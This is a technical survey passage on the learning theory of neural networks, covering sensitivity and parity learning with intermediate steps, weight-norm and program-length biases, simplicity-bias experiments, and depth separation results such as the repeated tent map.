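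Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, show that a function's average sensitivity does not by itself determine whether random weights can produce it. They prove that for almost every setting of the weights, once strings are long enough, there are some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs. The function that copies the first bit has none either, although its average sensitivity, or total influence, is only 1. Random weights therefore almost never compute either function on arbitrarily long strings. Yet transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, so the theorem does not predict what training achieves at those lengths.

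Which of the two 81-bit votes counts as simpler depends on how we summarise sensitivity. The nested vote has lower average sensitivity (total influence). But the flat vote has more inputs where no single flip changes the output, 82% compared with about 32% for the nested vote.

### Parity in two-bit steps

A transformer that writes out intermediate results avoids most of this difficulty. For the input 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, it can write the running parity 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, where each bit is the XOR of the previous running parity and the next input bit. The final answer still depends on every input bit, but each step has a total influence of at most 2, regardless of the string's length. Hahn and Rofin prove the general version for any machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. When they trained transformers to write out the running parity, sharpness stayed low even on strings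 of about 300 bits.

Low sensitivity at each step does not guarantee that training will find the steps, but two groups proved in October 2024 that training can find them for a harder task, in which the network must also discover which k bits count. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) explain why a network learns little from final answers alone. On random inputs, the parities of any two different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever set is correct, and a little noise hides the difference. Kim and Suzuki arrange the calculation as a tree of two-bit parities and train the network on every intermediate result. One gradient update is enough if training supplies the correct earlier results at each step, and log₂ k updates (five when k is 32) are enough if the network has to use its own, provided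 that a check blocks steps that depend on untrained ones.

In the experiments, a one-layer transformer had to find the parity of 8, 16 or 32 bits out of 64. With 32 relevant bits, training on the final answer made no progress. Training on the intermediate results also failed when the network depended on its own early mistakes. Both methods from the proofs succeeded. However, a fixed component of the network turned the average of two bits into their parity, so the network had to learn where to look for the two bits but not how to combine them.

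Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, train that operation too and count the examples needed. If a network has limited memory and sees its data a fixed number of times, the number of examples it needs without intermediate steps grows exponentially with k, the number of input bits that count toward the parity. With intermediate steps, it needs roughly n examples, where n is the length of the input. The steps help because each new running parity depends only on the previous one and a single input bit, which attention can pick out. In experiments with 100 input bits, a one-layer transformer without steps failed to learn the task within 10 million examples when four or more bits counted, while one with steps succeeded even when all 100 did.

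The limit on repeated data matters, because with six relevant bits out of 20, most transformers learned parity without intermediate steps after 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples. Training with steps took only five passes. So in small cases ordinary training can produce a sensitive function from final answers alone, but it needs many more passes through the data.

Later work extends the proofs to other kinds of training. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn such parities by imitating worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The transformer learns the steps one after another when it imitates examples, but all at once with reinforcement learning. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning guarantee for the parity of all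 the input bits when the network writes intermediate steps.

The written steps can also disappear after training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gradually replaces them with blanks, so the network's hidden layers have to compute the tree of two-bit parities. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, which learns to output the parity in a single step. Its activation function is a zigzag that equals 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones, so applying it to a count of ones gives the parity immediately. Training does not have to build a highly sensitive component because the design already includes one.

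*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) separates the effect of writing the steps from the effect of training on them. Transformers trained to write the steps computed parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps. Other transformers wrote nothing but were trained with the running results as targets, and they learned parity in 15 of 18 runs. Parity is maximally sensitive, so low sensitivity is a poor guide to what a transformer will learn when its training rewards the intermediate results.

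## Weight norm and program length

Parity has a very short program, so a learning process that favoured short programs would learn it easily, even though parity is sensitive to every input bit. No standard training method measures program length, but most keep the weights small, and recent theorems connect small weights to short descriptions for at least some kinds of network.

### What weight decay does

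Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction after each update. If the fraction is 0.1%, a weight that doesn't affect the training error halves about every 700 updates, while the error keeps pushing useful weights back up. In plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. The slope of λw² is 2λw, so a step of size η subtracts 2ηλw, a fixed fraction of w.

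Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so a penalty on weights is also a penalty on functions. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, define a function's representation cost as the smallest sum of squared weights, divided by the number of layers, with which a network of a given depth can compute it. Under weight decay, the best possible weights compute the function that best combines low error with low representation cost. To know which functions weight decay favours, we therefore need to know which ones have a low representation cost.

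### Small weights in a shallow network

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, answered this exactly for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit contributes v·max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a single bend and has slope vw on the other. They charge ½(v² + w²) for the unit and nothing for the constant b. Many pairs of v and w have the same product, and the cheapest pair has v and w of equal size, which costs |vw|. A bend therefore costs as much as the slope changes there, and the whole function costs

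max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral adds up all the changes in slope. The other term matters for functions like f(x) = x, which has a constant slope but still needs units to compute.

For example, we can treat the sum of the inputs to Kang's XOR network as a single input. The output's slope then starts at 0, changes to 1 and then to −1. These changes have sizes 1 and 2, so the minimum weight norm is 3. Kang's own weights have a norm of 3.5 because the second unit's weights are 1 and −2. Replacing those two weights with √2 and −√2 reduces the norm to 3 without changing the function.

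The formula shows why small weights mean a smooth function here. The slope of a wave with k cycles per unit of distance swings between 2πk and −2πk, so over one unit it changes by 8πk² in total. Making the wave ten times as fast multiplies this total by a hundred. For a ramp that rises by 1 over a distance d, the total change in slope is 2/d, which is 200 if d is 0.01, and for a sudden jump it is infinite.

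Savarese and colleagues also proved that joining the training points with straight lines, as the person with the energy log did with a ruler, always fits them with the smallest possible weight norm. Other curves usually achieve the same minimum, because a gradual turn needs the same weight norm as a sharp one if the total change in slope is the same. When they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points, both reached the minimum of 4.35 but learned different curves. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper, describes the learned function as a "locally adaptive linear spline", meaning a chain of straight pieces that bends more where the data require it.

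Ongie and Soudry (2019) showed in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* that the weight norm needed to represent a function of several inputs depends on how sharply the function bends in each direction. It also depends on the network's depth. Parkinson and colleagues found functions for which both the required norm and the number of examples needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of inputs in a network with one hidden layer, but only polynomially in a network with two. Any function that is easy to learn with one hidden layer is also easy to learn with two.

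Nobody has an exact formula for deeper networks like the one for a single hidden layer. Parkinson and colleagues report a conjecture that, as depth grows without limit, the cost approaches the function's "bottleneck rank", the fewest numbers to which the input can be reduced while still determining the output. A function of a thousand inputs that depends only on their total has rank 1, even if it varies wildly with that total. If the conjecture is right, small weights would be much weaker evidence of smoothness in very deep networks than in shallow ones.

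### Why norms multiply across layers

Adding an identical layer increases the sum of squared weights by a fixed amount, but it can multiply the function's steepness by a fixed factor. This is why the repeated tent map is extremely steep even though its sum of squared weights is small. To get guarantees about a deep network's behaviour, theorists therefore often multiply the norms of its layers instead of adding them.

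The product has the opposite fault, since it can be large when the layers together do very little. Suppose a layer copies nine positive numbers without changing them. It has nine weights equal to 1, so its norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 3. Ten such layers have a product of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, although they leave the input unchanged. The product is this large because it allows for the worst case, in which each layer stretches the previous layer's output as much as its norm permits.

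Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, finds that this multiplication is why such measures give loose bounds for deep computations. Jacot's alternative measure weights each connection by how much it affects the final output.

### Circuit size in residual networks

Jacot compares networks with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit can only approximate a function of real numbers, so the useful quantity is how many gates it needs for a typical error of ε. Suppose (r/ε)^γ gates are enough at every ε. The rate γ determines how quickly the number of gates grows as the error shrinks. If γ is 3, for example, halving the error takes eight times as many gates. For a given γ, the smallest r that works is the function's circuit norm.

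When γ is greater than 2, functions with a bounded circuit norm form a nearly convex set, meaning mixtures of them have nearly as low a norm. If a million functions each have norm 1, their average has a norm below a constant that depends on γ but not on the number of functions. This is surprising because the obvious circuit for the average contains a million smaller circuits.

Jacot's proof samples the functions at random instead. It uses rough circuits that take little computation for many of them, then adds small corrections from more accurate circuits for fewer and fewer. Because the corrections are small, a few samples average them well. When γ is above 2, the most accurate circuits account for most of the total computation, and only a few of them are necessary. Jacot calls this the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, since plain random sampling takes about 1/ε² samples to reach an error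 of ε. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for large language models, based on how slowly their error falls with more data.

Convexity would help because moving downhill in a convex problem leads to a best solution, without getting stuck at a worse one. By contrast, no known general method for finding the smallest circuit is much better than trying every possibility. Jacot has proved that the set of functions is nearly convex, but not that gradient descent finds its simplest member.

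To connect this to training, Jacot uses a measure R of the weights in residual networks (ResNets), where each layer adds its output to its input. In its simplest form, R is the size of each weight times how strongly the final output responds to that weight, summed over all the weights. If we delete connections at random and rescale the rest, keeping about (R/ε)² connections is enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is 250,000 connections, whether the network began with a million or a trillion. The rigorous version replaces each response with a worst-case bound on how much the later layers can amplify a change.

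The main theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the resulting ResNet norm. A function with a low norm has small circuits and varies in a controlled way, and a function with both properties has a low norm. The bounds do not quite match, because converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so 1,000 gates could become a million. Choosing the function with the lowest norm therefore guarantees only that the number of gates in its circuit is at most the square of the smallest number possible.

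This leaves a lot of room for misranking two behaviours. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only when a circuit's intermediate steps are highly irregular. For chains of smooth functions, the gap is much smaller. If each step has ten inputs and two derivatives, the best possible rate is 5. Jacot's method guarantees a rate of 6.5, while squaring the circuit's size would give a rate of 10.

Ordinary weight decay does not use Jacot's weighting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) says it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimize the weighted norm.

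### What happens when steps are composed

Jacot also has a bound for composed functions, which bears directly on the worry about building blocks. An error made in an early step passes through all the later ones, so each step counts in proportion to how much the later steps can stretch distances. Suppose there are L steps, each with circuit norm r, and each can stretch distances by a factor of at most s. Leaving out a constant, the norm of the whole is at most

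( (s^(L−1)·r)^p + … + (s·r)^p + r^p )^(1/p), where p = γ/(γ + 1).

With γ = 18, p is about 0.95, so this is close to ordinary addition:

| What each step can do to distances | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Halve them | 2.2r | 2.2r |
| Leave them unchanged | 11.4r | 23.6r |
| Double them | about 1,100r | about 1,130,000r |

When the steps leave distances unchanged, the bound for twenty steps is only slightly above twenty times the bound for one. When each step can double distances, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. So simple parts limit the complexity of the whole, but the limit is useful only if the later steps do not amplify small differences.

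The good case is worse when measured in gates. To keep the same final error, ten steps that leave distances unchanged must each be ten times as accurate as a single step would be, and with γ = 18 that takes 10¹⁸ times as many gates per step. The bad case can be too pessimistic, because the simplified formula above assumes that the stretching of successive steps always multiplies. Jacot's full bound instead uses how much all the later steps together stretch distances. If one step doubles all distances and the next halves them, the two cancel, and the pair adds no extra weight to the steps before it.

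### Easy to compute or smooth

Jacot's two-sided bound includes a measure of regularity called Hölder continuity, which limits the change in output to a constant times a power of the distance between inputs. Jacot describes computability and regularity as essentially "orthogonal", especially when there are many inputs.

A step function, which outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, is easy to compute but not regular. A circuit can compare the input with the threshold digit by digit, and each extra digit of accuracy takes only a few more gates. But the output jumps by 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, so its rate of change is unbounded. A residual network can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp, and its ResNet norm grows without limit as the ramp narrows.

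A smooth function can need a very large circuit. The number of different waves of a given frequency grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a circuit for a typical smooth function has to store the amplitude of each one. For an image with 3,072 inputs, Jacot's general construction for functions with limited slope needs 2³⁰⁷² times as many gates each time the error halves.

The ResNet norm increases with both the number of gates and steepness, so a behaviour that switches at a sharp threshold may have a tiny circuit but a high norm.

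### Program length depends on the language

A circuit uses each gate once, so it can be very large even when a short loop in code would do the same calculation. Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f in some universal language (one that can express any computation), however long that program takes to run.

K depends on the programming language. A program in one universal language also works in another if we attach a translator, so changing the language changes K by at most the translator's length. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, a function whose shortest program is a million bits longer than another's will still have the longer program in the new language, but a difference of 500 bits could be reversed.

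Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example with functions from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers. Three examples show that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. The function f₁(x) = x fits them, and so does

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. They disagree about 0, which f₁ maps to 0 and f₂ maps to 9. Most people find f₁ simpler, but a language that had f₂ as a basic operation would give f₂ the shorter program. In fact, any preference among functions counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, since we can always give the preferred functions the shortest codes.

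Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring complexity relative to the information a learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough to specify it for someone who has a copy. They prove that a predictor can substantially outperform an ideal learner only if the predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. This gives a basis for choosing the language, but it also means that the same function can be simple for one learner and complex for another.

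### Small weights in looped transformers

Musat's theorem concerns transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and gain one new position of memory each time, so they can carry out any computation a program can. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. The weight norm is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power p of at least 1, where p = 2 corresponds to ordinary weight decay. For the smallest norm that can compute f,

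smallest norm / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

This result requires fixed precision. In the shallow networks above, a weight can be arbitrarily small and add almost nothing to the norm. With fixed precision, every nonzero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm's sum of p-th powers, so a low norm requires few nonzero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. To describe a network with n nonzero weights, we can delete the units that receive no input, which leaves at most about n units. Recording where a weight goes then takes about log₂ n bits, so the whole network takes roughly n log₂ n bits, plus a fixed program that simulates transformers. A function with high K therefore cannot have a network with very few weights.

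In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the *positions* of the nonzero weights. A few nonzero entries can be arranged in a large grid in very many ways, so the choice of arrangement can encode many bits. A small circuit reads the grid one cell at a time and writes the program into memory. Another part of the network, whose size does not depend on the program, then runs it. Each nonzero weight in the grid encodes roughly log₂ K bits, which is why the formula contains a logarithm.

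If K is one million bits, log₂ K is about 19.9, so the formula gives around 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size. If K is two million, it gives about 96,000. But the theorem describes the limit as K grows, and a million bits is still far from that limit. At one million bits, the grid in Musat's proof would have about 375,000 nonzero entries, though a different grid could have fewer.

Musat's result is very different from the one for shallow networks, where small weights mean gradual changes in slope. A looped transformer of fixed size can compute parity for strings of any length, because it only has to update one bit at each step. The theorem doesn't penalize parity for changing its answer whenever an input bit flips. So a preference for small weights can imply smoothness in one architecture and short programs in another.

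Musat's result covers only the best possible weights, not the path that training takes. Under a suitably chosen penalty, these weights compress the data about as well as the best program would. But no training method is guaranteed to find them for every task, because such a method would let us estimate Kolmogorov complexity closely, which no algorithm can do in general.

### Random weights and simple functions

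If short programs took up most of the space of possible weights, training would tend to find them. Musat investigated whether they do in looped transformers and got a partly negative result. When all the weights are drawn independently and the network grows without limit, the chance of a small norm vanishes if the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit. If that number instead approaches a finite value, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether random networks with large norms might favour short programs anyway.

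Experiments on ordinary networks of fixed size have been more encouraging. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew random weights 100 million times for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, each with two possible outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If all were equally likely, the same function would almost never appear twice, but some appeared many times.

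The frequent functions were simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which gives a low score to lists whose parts repeat. The probability of a function stayed below a ceiling of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃ is the Lempel-Ziv score and a was about 0.38. An increase of ten in the score therefore lowered the ceiling by a factor of about 14. The network was capable of computing complex functions, because training could make it fit each of 1,000 functions chosen at random. Since the formula is only a ceiling, a simple function can still be rare.

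Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. When the true function was simple, the network made far fewer errors than a learner that picked at random from the functions consistent with the training data. This advantage disappeared when the true function was nearly as complex as possible.

Some property of the network other than its simplicity bias could have caused the success. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023) changed the strength of the bias by varying the typical size of the random starting weights in a ten-layer tanh network. Small weights put the network in an ordered regime, where nearby inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Large weights put it in a chaotic regime, where nearby inputs drift apart.

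The chaotic network, with weights eight times as large, was still strongly biased towards simple functions. Its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But each ten-point rise in the complexity score multiplies the number of functions by about 1,000, so each function has to be about 1,000 times less likely to compensate. The ordered network's bias nearly cancelled this growth, so it produced simple and complex functions about equally often. The chaotic network's bias was too weak to do so, and it mostly produced complex ones.

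After training on 64 inputs, both networks fitted the data perfectly. The ordered network made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Mingard and colleagues combined how often random weights produced functions of each complexity with how well such functions fitted the data, which also let them predict the main trends in the functions that training produced.

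This is good evidence that the strength of a simplicity bias affects what a network learns, and that a bias that is strong in absolute terms can still be too weak. But the evidence comes from functions with only 128 possible inputs, and the complexity score depends on the order in which the answers are written. In ReLU networks, the size of the weights hardly changed the bias.

### More data can favour complex features

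A network with a simplicity bias does not always learn the simplest rule that works reasonably well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest message that would let someone reconstruct the labels. The message describes a rule once and then corrects the rule's mistakes on each example, so its total length is

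bits for the rule + N × (bits of correction per example),

where N is the number of examples. For instance, suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.3. The simple rule gives the shorter message up to 5,000 examples, and the better rule does beyond that.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, in which networks had to decide whether the digit was below or above five. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape. In another version, a watermark gave a very reliable clue, but a network had to memorize many different patterns to use it. Networks used the digit's shape at first and switched to the watermark when they had enough data. The predicted and observed switching points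 had a correlation of 0.976 across all variations.

Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule by training a network on that clue alone and adding up the extra error it made before it had learned the clue, rather than by writing the rule in a programming language. A rule is short by this measure if the network learns it from few examples. This makes the theory practical but the result less surprising, because how easily networks learn each clue alone predicts which clue they will use when several are available. The result does not show that a network tends to use rules that a person could describe briefly. The predictions also assume that networks use one clue at a time, whereas the real networks shifted gradually between clues.

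### Does simplicity explain accuracy?

Even if networks prefer simple functions, that preference may not explain why they do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to this explanation in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. Classical learning theory has theorems connecting accuracy to the simplicity of a *class* of functions. If the class is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data, a function from it that fits the training examples will probably fit new ones about as well. Accounts of deep learning usually appeal instead to the simplicity of the *individual* function that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions.

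Either kind of simplicity can occur without the other. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, so each is short to write down, yet the class can separate arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points in every possible way. Conversely, a class could contain only a few functions, all extremely complicated, and the classical guarantee would still hold for it.

Musat derives a guarantee from the weight norm of an individual network. If the network fits its training data perfectly, its chance of an error on new data is, with high probability, at most roughly its description length divided by the number of examples. With 50,000 weights of the smallest size, the main term of that length is about 780,000 bits, so the guarantee is empty unless there are more examples than that. It is useful only if some network with a short description fits the data, and no theorem ensures that one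 does. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about similar compression guarantees, which depend on the assumption that real data have a suitable structure.

The experiments by Mingard and colleagues fit this criticism well. Their ordered network did better when the true function was simple, because its bias matched the task, but had no advantage when the function was very complex.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons why such a match might be common. The world might be simple in the relevant way, or people might collect and organize data so that simple patterns appear in them. Ebtekar and colleagues focus on which functions are easy to reach with the information a learner already has. For a pretrained network, that information can include its training data. A function that would need a long program if written from scratch may therefore need only a short addition to what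 the network has already learned.

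## What stacked layers can build from simple parts

The repeated tent map can be written as a short program, but its output varies rapidly. A learner biased toward short programs would therefore favour it, unlike one biased toward slowly varying functions. The map is also easy to calculate by hand, so it has become a standard example of what depth can do.

### Folding a line ten times

For inputs between 0 and 1, one tent is

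m(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

The first unit makes the output rise with a slope of 2. The second switches on when the input reaches ½ and changes the slope to −2, so the output reaches 1 and then falls back to 0. As Zhao points out, the output stays between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of these units.

Suppose we feed any function g the value m(x) instead of x. As x goes from 0 to ½, m(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the full graph of g appears in half the width. As x goes from ½ to 1, m(x) falls back to 0, and the graph appears again in reverse. Telgarsky (2015) calls m the mirror map for this reason in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. Each extra copy of m doubles the number of straight pieces, so ten copies produce 1,024 pieces with 20 ReLU units. In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend. The 1,024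 pieces meet at 1,023 bends, so that network needs at least 1,023 units.

Small differences between inputs grow just as fast. The inputs 0.3 and 0.301 become 0.6 and 0.602 after one copy, 0.4 and 0.528 after seven, and 0.8 and 0.224 after ten.

| Copies | Peaks | Steepest slope | ReLU units | Sum of squared weights | Units needed with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 10 | 182 | at least 31 |
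| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 20 | 382 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 782 | at least 1,048,575 |

Leaving out the constants, each extra copy adds the weights 2, −4, 2 and −4, whose squares total 40. In a network with a single hidden layer, the squared weights needed to match ten copies total at least about 4.2 million, according to the formula by Savarese and colleagues, because the slope has to change by 2,048 at every bend.

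In binary, the function is simpler still. One tent drops the first binary digit of x and, if that digit was 1, flips all the others. Repeating this ten times drops the first ten digits and, because most of the flips cancel, flips the rest only if the tenth was a 1. A circuit needs only eight XOR operations to output eight digits of the answer, even for ten thousand repetitions. Whether the output is above ½ depends on just two digits of the input, and as a function of those digits it has a total influence of 2.

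This function is extremely complex for its size when measured by slope and frequency, but simple when measured by program length, circuit size and the sum of squared weights. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes the functions that layers build in this way as complicated but with an "intrinsic rigidity", because they repeat the same pieces. Counting the pieces therefore overstates how much information the function contains.

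### Functions that shallow networks cannot match

Telgarsky used the tent map to prove a theorem about classification. Given 2ᵏ evenly spaced points on a line, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1, a network of 2k layers with two units each can label every point correctly. Each copy of the tent map takes two layers because Telgarsky wraps it in another ReLU, which changes nothing for inputs between 0 and 1. A network with l layers mislabels at least a sixth of the points if it has no more than 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units per layer. If k is 43, for example, the deep network labels every point correctly with 172 units, while a two-layer network with 524,288 units in each layer still mislabels at least a sixth of them.

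The proof counts the straight pieces in the function a network computes. If one function has 10 pieces and another has 20, their sum has at most 30, but composing them can give 200. Adding layers can therefore multiply the number of pieces, while extra units in a layer only add to it. As a result, a shallow network has too few pieces to fit labels that change from each point to the next.

The next year, Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) extended the result to inputs with any number of dimensions and to many kinds of unit. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64 over the unit cube. The deep network's advantage in units appears only when k is fairly large. At k = 10, it has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out only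 shallow networks with up to 1,024. At k = 20, those numbers are 24,012 and 1,048,576.

These theorems confirm that slowly varying layers guarantee little about a deep network. But the functions in the theorems have exponentially steep slopes, and the deep network has many more layers than the shallow one.

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a single extra layer can also make an exponential difference, without exponentially steep slopes. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they constructed a function and a probability distribution over inputs with two properties:

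- A three-layer network can compute the function with a width of about d^(19/4), up to a constant factor.
- Every two-layer network whose width is below a certain exponential in d has a mean squared error above a fixed constant, whatever its weights.

The function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can square each coordinate and add up the squares, then use its second hidden layer to turn the total into the right output. In a two-layer network, each hidden unit responds to a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the unit's output changes along only one direction and all its Fourier waves run along one line. A function of distance has waves running equally in all directions. Even allowing for the blurring from the input distribution, a moderate number of units covers only an exponentially small share of those directions.

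One extra layer can help a lot even when the function has a short description, such as "measure the distance, then look up the answer". The theorem holds for ReLU and other common activation functions, but only for a specially chosen input distribution.

The benefit of depth also depends on which parts are available. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to compute parity. Eldan and Shamir point out that a two-layer neural network can compute parity with a number of units proportional to the number of bits, because one unit can add up all the bits.

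### Separations between deeper networks

*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proves that adding one layer to a network of any fixed depth k ≥ 2 can exponentially reduce the width needed to compute some functions. For the previous decade, theorists had proved such a gap between fixed depths only when the shallower network had two layers. In Safran's proof, a network with k + 1 layers can compute a certain function of d inputs with a width proportional to d⁴, while a network with k layers has a squared error of at least 1/24 unless its width exceeds 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)). With 100 inputs and k = 2, that is about 6 × 10²⁷ units.

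The function's slope never exceeds 1, but the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Shrinking them to an ordinary range would make the function exponentially steep. Safran's construction therefore depends on an exponential scale in either the inputs or the slope, as the tent map does. Getting the same result without that scale, with the other conditions unchanged, would settle long-standing open problems about circuits when the shallower network has at least four layers.

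The advantage of depth also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Safran cites a proof by Hsu and colleagues that, if inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides from −1 to 1, a two-layer network of moderate width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy. There, depth can have an exponential advantage only for functions that get steeper as the number of inputs grows. But Safran and co-authors had earlier found an exponential advantage for depth with functions of bounded slope on a ball of radius 1, if the shallow network's weights stayed below an exponentially large limit. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) studies inputs that follow a bell curve. Its upper bound, written in the proof-checking language Lean, gives a three-layer network of width roughly d^3.5/ε that achieves an error of ε when the number of inputs, d, is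 large.

### Counting weights and examples instead of units

A practical network often has more units than training examples, so a theorem about the smallest possible width may be of little use in explaining what it learns. Parkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in their result on depth by allowing unlimited width and counting the examples needed by a learner that prefers small weights. Their target function takes two lists of d numbers, each scaled to length 1, multiplies matching entries and adds the products. It then passes the scaled total through a zigzag with 3d cycles. A three-layer network can calculate the products in its first hidden layer and the zigzag in its second.

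A two-layer network needs exponentially large weights to represent the target closely. With much smaller weights, it can fit a modest number of examples by computing a different function that agrees with the target on them. A learner that balances accuracy on the examples against small weights will therefore learn the wrong function until it has exponentially many examples, even if someone who knows the target chooses the best balance. With three layers, a number of examples proportional to d¹⁵ suffices for a given accuracy. This is still enormous for realistic d, though Parkinson and colleagues expect that fewer would be enough.

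This result matters for the prediction question because the same preference for small weights leads to different functions at different depths. But it assumes that training finds the weights with the best balance and does not cover how gradient descent would reach them. The target also varies faster as d grows, so it may be unlike most practical tasks.

The advantage also depends on how we measure weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm that compounds whenever successive layers enlarge their inputs. For the repeated tent map, this norm grows exponentially with the number of copies at every network depth, so extra layers help little or not at all. The norm would be large for the ten-copy map even though the sum of squared weights would be small. Jacot's composition bound also grows exponentially when every step can double distances.

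### Order and chaos in random networks

The functions in these theorems might be rare. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) addressed this possibility by studying very wide networks with random weights, mostly with tanh as the activation function. They tracked two nearly identical inputs through the layers. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by a factor χ, which depends on the typical sizes of the weights and added constants.

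If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, which Mingard and colleagues tested. With χ = 1.5, a small difference is about 58 times as large after 20 layers. The growth eventually stops because the outputs of tanh units cannot exceed 1 in size. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. With χ = 0.7, 20 layers shrink the difference to about 3% of its original size.

Poole and colleagues also sent a circle of inputs through the network. In the chaotic phase, its length grew exponentially with depth. Enlarging a circle flattens its curves, but the bends in the activation function keep adding new curvature, so the circle becomes a tangle. With a single hidden layer, the length can grow at most as the square root of the width (after adjusting for the number of units), so making the layer a hundred times as wide raises the limit only tenfold. Deep chaotic networks could fit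 rapidly varying random functions around the circle that a network with one hidden layer failed to fit, even with 10,000 units in that layer.

So complex functions are typical of deep networks in the chaotic phase, but engineers have good reason to avoid starting far inside it. The review *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes later work by Schoenholz and colleagues, who found that deep networks train well only at or near the boundary between the phases. The gradient passes back through the same layers, so it explodes in the chaotic phase and vanishes in the ordered one. Near the boundary, χ is close to 1 and small differences change little from layer to layer. Training can still move a network away from its starting point, so a network that starts near the boundary may still end up amplifying small differences.

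### How many pieces real networks use

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) measured how much of this theoretical capacity ordinary ReLU networks use. It counted linear regions, the areas of input space where the network computes a single linear function. Along a line, these regions are the straight pieces in the tent-map calculation. A network can in principle have exponentially many, but Hanin and Rolnick proved that, with ordinary random weights, the average number along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of units.

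A unit creates a new bend each time its incoming sum crosses the threshold where it switches on. To create many bends, the sum must swing widely or the threshold must be exactly where small swings cross it. Neither is likely with random weights of ordinary size, so each unit typically adds only a few bends. In the tent map, by contrast, every piece of the graph runs all the way from 0 to 1 and so crosses the next fold at ½. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of a sawtooth network destroyed most of this structure.

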